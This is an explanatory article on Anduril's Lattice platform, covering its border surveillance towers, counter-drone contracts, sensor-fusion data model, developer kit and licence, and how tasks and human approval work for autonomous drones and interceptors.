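# Anduril's Lattice: software for sensor fusion and command and control

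## What Lattice is and how it developed

Lattice is the software platform of Anduril Industries, an American defence company. It combines reports from radars, cameras and other sensors into one picture, helps operators identify what the sensors have found, and sends instructions to drones, other machines and weapons. Its first large customer was the US border agency, which runs it on surveillance towers. The US military has since bought it for defence against drones, and in June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the shared data layer of its new command system.

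Armed forces buy their radars, cameras, jammers and guns from many makers over many years, and much of this equipment cannot exchange data. NextGen Defense describes an Army contract for the western Pacific under which Anduril is to use Lattice to fuse data from existing but disconnected systems into a single operational picture.

Sensor fusion means combining reports from different sensors into one estimate of what is there and where it is. Suppose a small drone approaches an air base at night. A radar on the perimeter detects something moving two miles out but cannot tell it from a large bird. A radio receiver across the base picks up a control signal but gives only its direction. A camera could identify the object if someone pointed it at the right part of the sky. If the three systems are separate, three people have to watch three screens and coordinate by radio. With sensor fusion, if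 the direction of the signal lines up with the position the radar reports at the same moment, the software can treat the two reports as one object, turn the camera towards it and use the image to classify it.

The estimate then appears on a map that also shows the base's own aircraft and restricted areas, and it moves as the drone moves. This shared, continuously updated view is called the common operating picture. An officer checks it, confirms that the drone is not friendly, decides what to do and gives an order. Command and control, or C2, is the means by which commanders learn what is happening, make decisions, and direct people and machines. An effector is the device that acts on the drone, such as a jammer, gun or interceptor.

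In Project TALOS, a British Ministry of Defence project to protect personnel and infrastructure, Lattice works with towers, ground sensors and Anduril's Ghost 4 drones, according to Janes. It alerts operators to intruders on the ground or drones in the air and presents options for dealing with them.

### One name, several parts

Anduril uses the name Lattice for several products. The core platform, which is called Lattice Command and Control in the company's profile on the jobs site Built In, holds the shared picture and routes tasks to machines. Lattice Mesh is the networking software that shares data among separate devices and sites. Lattice for Mission Autonomy lets one operator direct a team of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles or boats. The Lattice SDK, a software development kit, gives other companies the tools and documentation to connect their own sensors, machines and applications. The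 distinction between these products matters when reading about contracts and trials. For example, a border tower's success in telling a person from a deer is evidence that Lattice can classify objects, but only weak evidence that it can steer several drones at once.

Anduril's announcements and the trade press often call Lattice an "operating system", though "integration layer" would be more exact. A computer's operating system, such as Windows or Linux, manages one machine's processor, memory and storage so that programs can use them without separate code for every model of hardware. Lattice also sits between applications and equipment, but the equipment is a collection of separate machines, and a radar or drone connected to Lattice still needs its own operating system. Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs Record Award To Provide Counter-UAS To SOCOM* uses "operating system" in this sense, for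 a platform that works with sensors and countermeasures from Anduril and other vendors.

### The border towers

Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and venture capitalists started Anduril in 2017, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril's market inroads pay off with a $1B counter-unmanned system win* (2022). An early customer was Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that includes the Border Patrol. According to the company's own chronology in ASDNews' *Anduril Deploys 300th Autonomous Surveillance Tower (AST)* (2024), CBP tested five towers near San Diego in 2019 and turned them into a formal acquisition programme in 2020. Nextgov reported in July 2020 that CBP planned to deploy up to 200 towers.

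The border already had cameras, but CBP lacked people to watch them. In 2006 the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, spent $5 million on border cameras and invited the public to monitor the footage online. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports that visits to the site fell steadily, since miles of empty border make dull viewing. Lattice automates the watching. Each tower is about 30 feet tall and carries a radar and a camera. The software classifies whatever moves within range and alerts agents, who decide whether to investigate. The Big Bend Sentinel's *Border Patrol installs new surveillance towers in Big Bend region* (2021) gives categories ranging from a human to a bird to an incoming cruise missile, though border towers have little opportunity to test the missile category. CBP's own description is more modest. In a release reprinted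 in Texas Border Business' *Big Bend Sector Expands High-Tech Border Security*, the agency says the towers distinguish people from vehicles and reduce false alarms from animals.

Dave Maass, a critic who directs investigations at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told The Markup for *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) that Anduril's towers used computer vision to detect, identify and track objects as well as to point the camera. He said every other vendor had been trying to catch up.

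The number of towers grew quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 244 delivered Anduril towers in its February 2024 assessment. The 300th followed that September, and CBP now has more than 350 of the standard model. In December 2025 it ordered over 200 of a longer-range version for $363 million. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports that the company had delivered more than 40 by the time it announced the order. The new tower is 80 feet tall and, by the company's figures, detects and classifies objects more than five miles away. It also costs more. DHS approved up to 67 standard towers for $62.8 million in 2022, a little over $900,000 each, whereas the new contract comes to up to $1.8 million a tower, if towers are all it covers.

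CBP has other tower suppliers besides Anduril. In June 2026, GAO gave two totals for CBP's towers from all suppliers, 803 and 830, and reported a plan to reach about 2,300 by March 2034.

#### How well the towers work

There is little official evaluation of the towers. In 2021 CBP set three key requirements for them: detection, availability and data transmission. In 2024 GAO listed all three as met for two older tower types, the Integrated Fixed Towers and the Remote Video Surveillance System, but did not list Anduril's. GAO's two later assessments list them as met for "legacy towers", a group that includes Anduril's, but mention no new test that would explain the broader wording. Anduril's longer-range model passed a CBP acceptance test in November 2024, according to HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry*. Such a test establishes that a product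 meets the buyer's specification. None of these sources reports how often the software misses a person or raises a false alarm, the figures that matter most for classification software.

Programme officials told GAO that two tower types fell short of the required 94 percent availability between October 2023 and March 2024, and blamed a lack of money for repairs. GAO did not name the two types, but they were probably the older Integrated Fixed Towers and Remote Video Surveillance System, because officials in 2026 named these two as having improved thanks to spare parts and new radars, cameras and power equipment.

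GAO most firmly criticised the management of the combined tower programme, which had run since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets what a programme should cost and when it should deliver. CBP officials attributed this to fluctuating funds and to directed purchases of Anduril's towers, which kept changing the plan.

CBP's case for the towers rests mostly on its own counts. It says that in the Big Bend sector of west Texas, the towers made 18,339 detections from April 2021 onwards, which led to 12,192 apprehensions. That is a respectable ratio of about two arrests for every three detections, but it leaves out everyone the towers missed and doesn't show how many of those arrests agents would have made anyway. The Big Bend Sentinel's *Number of migrants crossing in the Big Bend drops sharply* (2024) reported that Border Patrol officials gave the towers as the main reason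 for a fall in crossings there, while other people in the region pointed to changes in asylum policy and feuding between cartels.

Arrest figures on their own reveal little about how well Lattice works, because CBP can cite a rise as detection and a fall as deterrence. RAND's *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures* found strong evidence linking Integrated Fixed Towers, which are not Anduril's, to fewer apprehensions, and took this as a sign of deterrence. But arrests would also fall if people walked around the towers, which an official quoted in Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego* said they often did.

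According to the 2026 assessment, CBP had planned to build its own common operating picture, a government programme to bring all Border Patrol sensors into one view. The programme received no funding in 2024 or 2025 and effectively stopped; DHS has since renamed it and folded it into the tower programme. Officials told GAO that some of Anduril's towers were meanwhile using Lattice to combine data from scattered systems, and they were optimistic that this could serve as a substitute until DHS settled the matter.

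#### Privacy objections

The main civil-liberties objection is that the towers also watch people who live near the border. EFF (2026) calls the network "indiscriminately trained on towns, school playgrounds, backyards, and vehicles". It has documented Anduril towers in public parks in Laredo and Roma, Texas, and outside an RV park in Mission, Texas. EFF says the Mission tower could not view the border without also capturing the community.

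In 2026, CBP wanted to put an Anduril tower in San Clemente, California, on a ridge a mile and a half inland that overlooks most of the city. The agency said the tower would watch for boats offshore. City officials proposed a lease that would forbid surveillance of neighbourhoods. CBP refused the clause and offered instead to configure the tower to avoid scanning residential areas, according to EFF's article *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower*. A setting is a weaker protection than a lease term because the agency can change it without asking anyone. One council member, Enmeier, told Voice of OC that the lease would run for 20 years, across several presidencies, and could lead to facial recognition. Another, Victor Cabral, dismissed the privacy concerns and noted that the city also rents property to cellular companies.

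In a December 2024 inventory of its AI systems, DHS classed a CBP system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles at the border as not affecting people's rights, reasoning that an agent reviews the output before acting. The entry, as described in Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, does not name Anduril, but the system has the same function as Anduril's. The article objects that the whole purpose of such a tool is to set off the steps that end in someone's detention. That seems right, since an agent's review may well catch an animal misidentified as a person but does not protect a resident whom the camera correctly identified as a person.

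### Counter-drone defence and the 2022 award

On the border, Lattice's task ends when it sends an alert. Defence against drones is more demanding because the object is small and airborne, there may be very little time, and somebody has to stop it. Lattice therefore had to connect to effectors as well as sensors, many of them from other companies. In the summer of 2021 Anduril won a five-year, $99 million agreement for counter-drone technology with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms.

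Anduril won a much larger contract on January 19, 2022, when US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) chose it from twelve bidders as its "systems integration partner" for countering drones. The company was to join sensors and countermeasures into a layered defence at sites in the United States and abroad. Breaking Defense (2022) called the contract Anduril's largest to date and reported that SOCOM could also buy the equipment as a service, with the setup adapted as threats changed.

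This contract, usually described as a billion-dollar deal, has a ceiling of $967,599,957 on orders over ten years. The government committed $1,096,092 at the time of award, about a tenth of one percent of the ceiling, according to the Pentagon notice reproduced by UAS Vision. The award was not yet strong evidence that the rest of the military would follow. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, told Breaking Defense that SOCOM had long been the department's most entrepreneurial buyer and that the larger services remained highly averse to risk. The Marine Corps did later give Anduril a ten-year programme, worth up to $642 million, to protect its bases from small drones.

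### Teams of machines, outside developers and the Army

In May 2023 Anduril announced Lattice for Mission Autonomy. The software had mainly been used to find and track other people's machines, and was now also meant to manoeuvre friendly ones. ExecutiveBiz lists its functions as autonomous piloting, coordinated movement of several craft and management of their communications, all under a single operator. In a later Navy exercise, Integrated Battle Problem 24.1, operators used Lattice as their common operating picture and to adjust the position, speed and sensor coverage of uncrewed vehicles, according to the company's account in Defense Advancement's *Battle Exercise Demonstrations for Simultaneous Command and Control Software*.

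The SDK lets outside developers connect their own equipment to Lattice, so the platform's growth is no longer limited by how fast Anduril's engineers can write a link to each new radar. This meant that interfaces once internal to Anduril had to be stable and clear enough for outsiders to use. UAS Vision's *Anduril’s Lattice Showcased in US Central Command’s Desert Guardian 1.0* reports that sensor teams at this military exercise connected their own equipment using the published documentation, without direct support from Anduril. This is also a company account, but the claim is specific.

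The Army then made larger commitments. In November 2025 it selected Lattice as its counter-drone fire-control platform, which links a detected target to the weapon that will engage it. Singsit (2025) reports that the choice followed a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground, in which Lattice integrated within hours a sensor and an effector that had not been disclosed beforehand. In March 2026 the Army combined some 120 to 130 existing Anduril orders into one contract with a term of five to ten years and a ceiling of $20 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. As with SOCOM, the Army has not promised to spend that much.

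On June 22, 2026, the U.S. Army (2026) announced that Anduril would lead the common data layer of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its programme to replace separate command systems with a connected one. Lattice has to carry data among the applications, sensors and units of whole divisions, a much broader job than tracking drones around a base. The data mesh combines Lattice with Foundry, a data platform from the software company Palantir. A third firm, Raft, supplies the registries and the tools that translate data between formats.

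## Connecting sensors and building the shared picture

Software has to translate reports from different makers' equipment into one format before Lattice can compare them. According to Lockheed Martin (2024), its Q-53 radar sent data to Lattice during the Desert Guardian exercise in November 2024, and Lattice added the data to a common air picture. Anduril's public developer documentation shows how such a connection works, including the individual data fields.

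### From detection to entity

Take the air base from the earlier example, where the perimeter radar detects a small flying object at two in the morning. An integration, Anduril's term for software that connects another system to Lattice, takes the radar's message and rewrites it as an entity. This is Lattice's standard record for anything that matters to an operator. In simplified form, it might look like this:

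| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | track-0417 |
| Live | Yes |
| Expiry time | 02:10:00 |
| Integration that created the record | Perimeter radar |
| Template | Track |
| Position | Latitude, longitude, altitude |
| Friendly, neutral or hostile | Unknown |
| Environment | Air |
| Time of the radar's report | 02:00:00 |
| Position uncertainty | Standard deviation of 30 m |
| Type | Blank |

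Anduril's *Entities overview*, the main guide to these records, compares an entity to "a bag of components". Each component holds one kind of information, and most are optional. The first four fields in the table are required for ordinary entities, and the next four make this one a track. The rest depend on what data the sensor provides. Other programs use an entity according to the components it has, so one with a position can appear on the map, and one with a task catalogue can receive instructions.

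The object is a track because sensors are following it and friendly forces do not control it. Tracks need not be hostile; the guide's examples include a friendly aeroplane and a bird. The radar is an asset because it belongs to the base and may accept tasks. If an officer draws a restricted zone around the runway, that zone is a geo-entity, a point or shape on the map that may not correspond to anything physical.

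Some sensors, such as the base's radio receiver, give a direction but no position. Anduril's field-by-field reference, *Entity*, describes a line of bearing for this case, which runs from the sensor towards the source. The reference also has fields for the uncertainty of a position, a track quality score from 0 to 15, and the estimated number of objects in a group that the sensor cannot separate.

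### Keeping the record current

When the integration publishes the record, Lattice notifies every listening program of a new entity. As the object moves, the integration publishes again under the same identifier, and Lattice notifies those programs of the update. The record ends when its expiry time passes or the integration marks it as no longer live. The sample code for a track in Anduril's *Publish entities to Lattice* sends a report every second, each time setting the expiry to ten minutes ahead.

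If the radar's link fails, a drone's symbol stays at its last reported position until the record expires. In ten minutes, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 12 kilometres. A shorter expiry time removes outdated symbols sooner, but it can also remove a drone that has only passed behind a building. Once the symbol has gone, an operator cannot tell from the map alone whether the drone has left or the radar has stopped reporting.

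A less obvious fault is that timestamps can cause Lattice to discard valid updates. To save processing, Lattice checks the time of the source's report instead of comparing the full records, and Anduril warns that it discards an update if that time has not changed. Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, the documentation of a package that may not be Anduril's own, gives a stricter rule that the new time must be later than the old one. Under that rule, one report from a clock running ten minutes fast would block every correct report for the next ten minutes. The drone's symbol would stay frozen on the map while the radar continued to track the drone.

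A restart can also remove records. If an integration has not republished an entity in the five minutes before a restart, Lattice does not restore it, even if the developer set it never to expire. This is harmless for a track that gets a new report every second, but it can be dangerous for a keep-out zone that an integration published once, months earlier, and that everyone assumes is still there. Developers who know the rule can prevent this by republishing such records regularly.

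Missing components cause smaller but more frequent problems. Anduril treats incomplete records as normal, because a partial report may still be useful, and tells developers to write programs that can handle the gaps. A program that expects every track to have an altitude may fail when one lacks it. Lattice chooses map icons by matching the type name exactly, so "HELICOPTER" and "HELICOPTER (HELO)" count as different types. An unrecognised type gets a generic icon for air, land or sea, or an "unknown" symbol if the environment is missing too.

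Lattice has two components for position and movement. Anduril's *Get entity* recommends the more detailed one for tracks and warns that filling in both can make the record inconsistent.

### Matching and combining reports

A camera now detects something in the same part of the sky, and its integration publishes a second track. In fusion, the software first works out whether the two tracks are of the same object. If they are, it combines them into a single estimate.

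The following example uses the standard textbook method, which may differ from Anduril's. Suppose the drone is flying along a straight runway and the only unknown is how far along it is. The radar puts it at 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 30 m, and the camera puts it at 1,040 m with a standard deviation of 10 m. A standard deviation measures the typical size of a sensor's error. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between their reports is

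√(30² + 10²) ≈ 31.6 m.

The 40 m gap is about 1.3 times that figure. Two reports of the same object would differ by at least this much roughly a fifth of the time, so the software can match these reports despite the gap.

To combine them, the method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The radar's weight is 1/900 and the camera's 1/100, so the camera counts nine times as much:

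(1,000 × 1/900 + 1,040 × 1/100) ÷ (1/900 + 1/100) = 1,036 m.

The standard deviation of the result is 1 ÷ √(1/900 + 1/100), or about 9.5 m. This is slightly better than the camera's estimate alone, so even a poor sensor improves the result. Trackers must also account for movement between reports. They commonly use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's current position and then weights that prediction against the new measurement in much the same way.

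The calculation still gives a result when the match is wrong. Two drones flying 40 m apart could produce exactly these reports, and the software would then show one drone at 1,036 m, with an apparent accuracy of 9.5 m, instead of two. A stricter limit on the gap between reports reduces this risk but makes the software show more single objects as two. If the limit were one combined standard deviation, the software would reject about a third of true matches. With a limit of three, it would accept reports up to 95 m apart. *Track Correlation*, a manual from another manufacturer, Navtech Radar, describes the same trade-off, in which wide settings join unrelated tracks and narrow ones make it harder for any tracks to match.

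Both steps also depend on each sensor reporting its own accuracy correctly. Suppose the radar's integration reports a standard deviation of 10 m when the true figure is 30 m. The same 40 m gap is now 2.8 combined standard deviations, and a system with a limit of two would show one drone as two separate drones. If the limit were three, the software would accept the match but place the drone at 1,020 m, halfway between the two reports, even though the radar's is less accurate. In a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Design Methodologies for 21st Century Entity Correlation*, Watson (2021) argued that existing military tools ignore such differences between sources and lose accuracy as the sources become more varied. The thesis is about correlation software in general and does not mention Lattice. Anduril's data model has an optional component for each source's uncertainty, but Lattice depends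 on the integration to fill it in accurately.

#### What Anduril has published about fusion

Anduril has published the format in which Lattice records a match. One entity becomes the primary, which represents the whole set on the map, and the others become secondaries. An operator who thinks the software has joined two different objects can separate them, and Lattice saves that decision so the automatic matcher does not join them again.

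A match can be local to one node, which is a device or site on the network, or global, which means it is shared with every node. A person's match overrides an automatic one only if both are local or both are global. Otherwise, according to Anduril, the local match always takes precedence. An automatic local match at one command post can therefore override, at that post, a match that an analyst elsewhere made by hand and shared with everyone. This makes some sense, since the local post may have better sensor coverage of the object, but it means that two posts can count different numbers of drones even when both systems are working as designed.

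The matching method is much less clear. Anduril's guide explains how to send data to a "fusion engine" that can correlate a track with other sources, but it does not give the engine's algorithm, thresholds or error rates, so an outside engineer cannot tell from it how far to trust the results. Anduril has also acquired Mimir, software from Numerica that, as Janes reports, provides tracking, track correlation and fusion across a whole theatre of operations. Janes describes plans to combine Mimir with Lattice, but those plans do not establish whether Mimir now does the matching described in the developer guides.

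### Recording what an object is and whose side it is on

Fusion gives the object a position. Its type goes into two text fields, a general one such as "UAV" (an uncrewed aircraft) and a more specific one such as a size class. The camera's image may show what the object is, and Anduril's *Principles* says that its towers analyze images on the tower itself. The guides explain how to record a type but not how the towers' software determines it. They don't give rates for missed or mistaken identifications, nor does the public evaluation of the border towers.

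Lattice records uncertainty about position as a number, but these type fields do not include a probability. An integration can use a cautious label such as "possible person" or "possible car", each with its own map icon. These labels are easy to read but hard to use in calculations, because an operator cannot tell whether "possible" means 40 percent or 90 percent.

The label for allegiance, which Anduril calls disposition, has six values: unknown, friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspicious and hostile. A machine often makes the first judgement. Anduril writes that in most cases the asset following a track assesses its disposition and updates it as more information arrives, for example from suspicious to hostile.

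A person can revise the label through an override. Anduril's *Override entity components* gives the example of a surveillance tower that publishes a track as unknown, which an operator then marks as suspect under standing procedures. Lattice leaves the tower's data unchanged and applies the operator's value over it each time a new report arrives. Otherwise, the tower's next message would restore the old label. The drawback is that if a later report identified the aircraft as friendly, the operator's label would still override that identification until someone changed or removed the label.

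Lattice shares overrides with every node, and if two people change the same field at the same time, the last change wins, regardless of rank or evidence. Lattice also records only who made the latest override for each field, so an investigator would need separate logs to find out why an aircraft had carried a hostile label earlier. This matters because the label can influence what people and weapons do next.

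### Sharing the picture over poor links

Lattice Mesh lets units exchange data directly. In a traditional network, sensors send their data to a headquarters, which processes it and sends it back out. This takes time, and an enemy can cut everyone off by jamming or destroying the links to the headquarters. In company text published by ASDNews (2026), Anduril says vehicles, command posts and even individual soldiers can become nodes on the mesh. Each node publishes the data it has and subscribes to the data it needs.

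Data from other companies' sensors still needs translating. Breaking Defense's *Decentralizing battle data* (2024) cites Thomas Keane, an Anduril senior vice president, as saying that Lattice Mesh had translators for more than a hundred types of sensor. A radar's integration publishes an entity only to the nearest node, and the mesh passes it on. If one link fails, data can take another path, an Anduril representative named Ringel told the Australian website EX2. Administrators can also limit which entities go to which nodes, which saves bandwidth and keeps sensitive data from units that should not have it.

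When a unit loses every link, routing can't help, and the unit keeps working from its own copy of the picture, which gradually falls behind. An earlier edition of Anduril's *Entities overview* calls the shared picture eventually consistent, meaning that the copies converge once the nodes can exchange data again, but gives no figure for how long that takes. Until then, two commanders may be looking at different maps, though each map may be accurate about what its own sensors can see.

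Developers must also choose between speed and certainty when they publish. With the slower method, the sender waits for Lattice to confirm each record and learns at once if one is malformed. With the faster method, the sender streams records without waiting, but it gets no warning about invalid ones and loses any records still queued if the connection breaks. A missing report on a drone's track hardly matters because another follows a second later, but a missing zone could matter a great deal if the sender publishes it only once.

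Verdict's *Anduril Industries files patent for secure communication system with lattice mesh* describes a patent application for the network, in which devices join publishing groups and receive encryption keys. The system also includes a "backfill database", presumably to supply messages that a device missed while it was offline. The product in service may work differently from the system in the application.

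In late 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) awarded Anduril a three-year, $100 million contract to expand Lattice Mesh. The award followed years of prototyping with several combatant commands, according to ASDNews' *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement* (2024). Margaret Palmieri, then the office's principal deputy, told Breaking Defense that the mesh was very good at moving data quickly between frontline units but was "not the answer for everything", because a headquarters needs far more data to plan over hours or days.

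### The developer kit and the word "open"

Anduril released the Lattice SDK in December 2024, about a week after the CDAO contract, with ten initial partners, including Oracle, Textron and the boat-maker Saronic. Keane told Breaking Defense that the company wanted to stop being a bottleneck and that third parties could now publish apps and data to the mesh "without relying on Anduril".

The kit gives developers access to three services, which Anduril's *The Lattice API* lists as entities, tasks and objects. Entities are the records described above, tasks are instructions to machines, and objects are stored files. Anduril supplies code libraries in Go, Java, Python, TypeScript and Rust. Developers can test their integrations in sandboxes, which are copies of Lattice filled with invented data, and inspect the results in a debugging console. Anduril's list of changes also includes instructions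 for AI coding agents on writing integrations, and a preview of a service that puts live video on the shared map.

The documentation is public and the sandboxes are free, but developers have to request access to the sandboxes. Anduril's *Building with Lattice* offers test environments to "qualified developers", and the current sign-in instructions refer to the email address a developer applied with. The *Lattice SDK Python Library* directs users who need help to their Anduril representative. These conditions are not unusual for military software, but they do qualify Keane's phrase "without relying on Anduril".

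Anduril's licence for the Lattice software development kit, dated April 14, 2025, is free of charge and lets developers keep the rights to the applications they build. But they may use the kit only for applications that work with Lattice or other compatible Anduril technology, and Anduril alone decides what counts as compatible. They may not use the kit to build for another platform, although they may write a separate version for a competitor without it. They may not modify or redistribute the kit, except for components under open-source licences. Anduril can change the kit or stop providing it without notice, and if Anduril ends the agreement, the developer must delete every copy.

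It is unclear whether Anduril has since revised these terms, as it may with any new release. Version 5.13.0 of its Java library, *lattice-sdk*, which was available in June 2026, still names the same licence agreement.

Anduril uses the phrase "open data exchange" to mean that all its products and apps share standard data models, so a system that uses those models can work with the others without much prior coordination. Lattice is open in that sense, and the Desert Guardian exercise suggested that a radar company can write its own integration without Anduril's engineers. But the radar company still needs Anduril's continuing permission to use the kit, and it has to follow Anduril's changes. In December 2025, Anduril's *Updated SDKs* (2025) announced that Anduril had modelled one entity component incorrectly and that any developer who used it would have to change their code. Anduril later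 found a discrepancy in its data definitions that had caused some fields to be processed incorrectly, and the fix again required some developers to update their programs. If several companies had governed the standard jointly, outsiders would have had a say in such changes.

Government customers can negotiate better terms than the standard licence. Under a British contract published on Contracts Finder, the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a NATO headquarters in England, keeps ownership of its data and algorithms and can export them in standard formats at no extra cost. It also receives government-purpose rights to the adapters that connect Lattice to outside sources. Lattice itself stays under Anduril's commercial licence, so the headquarters could take its data and adapters elsewhere but would have to replace Lattice. Replacing it becomes harder as more units use it, a problem the US Army may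 face.

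## Assigning tasks, directing autonomous teams and keeping human control

Suppose the operator at the air base wants a closer look at the unknown drone on the map. This request becomes a task, a structured instruction that Lattice routes to a machine, software service, group or person able to carry it out. Anduril's *Tasks overview* calls all of these "taskable agents".

### From request to result

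The base has its own camera drone for such work. Before the drone can receive tasks, its integration must add the kinds of task it can perform to the task catalogue in its entity record. One kind is "VisualId", identifying an object by sight. An older Anduril guide, *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, says Lattice will not send an agent any task missing from its catalogue, so nobody can order a strike from a drone that lists only camera tasks.

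The operator selects track-0417, fills in the details and presses "Execute Task". For a VisualId task, the details include which object to identify, how fast to fly, what distance and angle to keep from the object, and when the task expires. Lattice's Task Manager then routes the task to the camera drone. If the drone's software is not listening for tasks at that moment, the task fails to send.

The drone's software reports that it has received the task, then that it is carrying it out, and can add progress notes and errors. At the end it marks the task as done successfully or done unsuccessfully, and after that nobody can change the status. The software determines success itself, so if the camera drone photographs a goose and its software misidentifies the goose as track-0417, the task is marked successful while the real drone is still flying.

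Cancelling a task does not always work. Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* explains that Lattice cancels a task immediately if it has not yet been sent to an agent. After that, Lattice can only forward the cancellation request, which the agent's software may reject. The guide's sample rejection reads "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled." A rejection matters far more for a weapon than for a camera drone, and whether a weapon accepts the request depends on how its integrator wrote the code.

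Lattice uses the same task format for cameras and weapons. The older guide lists 19 task types, from zooming a camera to "Strike". A Strike task has fields for the target, the number and type of weapons, the desired time of impact and the angle of approach, but none for a person's approval. A software service can also be the author of a task, as in one of Anduril's code samples. This is useful because a radar's software could request a camera check on every new track without waiting for anyone. But the task format alone does not keep a person in charge of weapons, so that safeguard has to come from the operator's screen, the unit's permissions or the weapon's own software.

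### One operator, many machines

An operator who gave ten drones separate tasks would have to keep them apart, decide which should inspect each new object and reassign the work whenever one dropped out. Lattice for Mission Autonomy handles this coordination as well as the piloting. It also identifies threats and manages the team's communications and electronic emissions. An enemy can locate an aircraft by its radar or radio signals, so a team of four might keep three radars off while the fourth transmits and shares what it finds, then swap roles before the enemy can act on the transmitting aircraft's position.

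An operator might direct such a team with an area-search task, which specifies the place to search, the craft taking part, and the zones they must stay inside or avoid. The software has to work out individual routes, because the task does not set them. When the product launched, Defense Daily described it as running autonomous systems "under human supervision", from planning to post-mission review.

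The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often they need help. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, ten drones take up all the operator's time. Better autonomy reduces this routine work, but it helps much less when a fault affects every machine at once.

#### Drone boats off California

In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice stopped in the water during a US Navy exercise off California, The Wall Street Journal reported that November. The boats, built by BlackSea Technologies, had rejected their commands and gone into idle as a safety measure. Sailors later warned in writing of safety violations and possible loss of life. Anduril replied that such setbacks are normal in weapons development and do not point to a fundamental flaw in its technology.

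Anduril is right that exercises exist partly to expose faults, and stopping is usually sensible when a boat cannot interpret its commands. But a dozen stopped boats are a hazard to other vessels, and a single operator cannot recover them all at once. The incident is also a warning about running one company's software on another company's boats. A fault can lie in either product or in the link between them, and sailors at sea may be unable to tell quickly which it is.

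Undersea vehicles are even harder to supervise because radio barely penetrates seawater. An operator may have to set the limits of a task before the vehicle dives, then wait for it to surface to learn the result.

#### Whose software flies the YFQ-44A

Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet also called Fury, has flown with Lattice and with software from a competitor, Shield AI. Anduril built it for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which aims to pair drones with crewed fighters. The jet's flight autonomy software handles takeoff, basic navigation and landing, while its mission autonomy software determines how to carry out a pilot's orders. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots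 Midflight*. A government-owned standard separates the two so that the Air Force can buy an aircraft from one company and its mission software from another.

The YFQ-44A began flying in October 2025 with Anduril's own flight software, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). Anduril's mission software took longer. The company had learned in mid-2025 that the Air Force had not selected it for the next stage of prototyping. In *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*, Prus reports that Anduril admitted it needed to test faster, better explain why its software took particular actions, and make the software behave in ways that felt natural to military pilots. The company rebuilt the product with its own money and brought in former fighter pilots.

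On February 24, 2026, a YFQ-44A flew a series of tests under Shield AI's software, Hivemind, then switched in midair to Lattice for Mission Autonomy and repeated the same tests. This is good evidence that the Air Force's standard allows software to be swapped, but little evidence of which product is better. Lattice flew the aircraft again in March on a more complex mission.

In June the Air Force let Anduril back into the competition and gave it, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace six-month contracts to improve their mission software. One or two of them will then get another six months, and the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of six approved companies, and according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, it will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.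 Anduril will build some of the aircraft whether or not they use Lattice.

Two flights this autumn tested teamwork more directly. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A, whose autonomy software carried them out in simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In November, several CCAs running Hivemind software flew in formation for the first time and practised air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Hivemind's maker, a competitor of Anduril, thus reached this milestone before Anduril, which sells Lattice for Mission Autonomy for this kind of coordinated flying.

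### Drone defence, step by step

The Marine Corps has described how people and software share the work in its system for protecting bases, which Anduril supplies. The system's interceptor, called Anvil, is a quadcopter that destroys small drones. According to Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026), Anvil tracks its target autonomously but intercepts it only on an operator's command. Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition* (2025) gives more detail on the middle of the process in the Army's version, where the software calculates how to hit the target and recommends or assigns an effector. Together with Anduril's developer guides, these accounts suggest the following division of work:

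| Step | Software or person |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting the drone | Software |
| Combining sensor reports into one track | Software |
| Getting a camera image | Software, or an operator who requests it |
| Labelling the track hostile | Software or an operator; an operator can override the software |
| Choosing an effector | Software recommends or assigns one |
| Ordering the interception | Operator, in the Marine Corps system |
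| Following the target | Software on the interceptor |
| Recording the result | Software |

The operator gives approval late in this process, after software may already have classified the drone as hostile and picked the weapon. Whether that approval is a real check depends largely on how much time the operator has.

The radar detects the drone in the earlier example about 3,200 m away. If the drone flies at 20 m/s and the defenders want to stop it at least 500 m from the base, they have 135 seconds. If the camera needs 30 seconds to get a usable image and the interceptor needs 40 to reach its target, the operator has 65 seconds to decide, which is enough to look at the image and check for friendly flights. But if ten drones arrive together, the operator has 6.5 seconds for each. A single drone flying at 50 m/s would cover the same distance in 54 seconds, less than the 70 that the camera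 and interceptor need, so the operator would have no time to decide.

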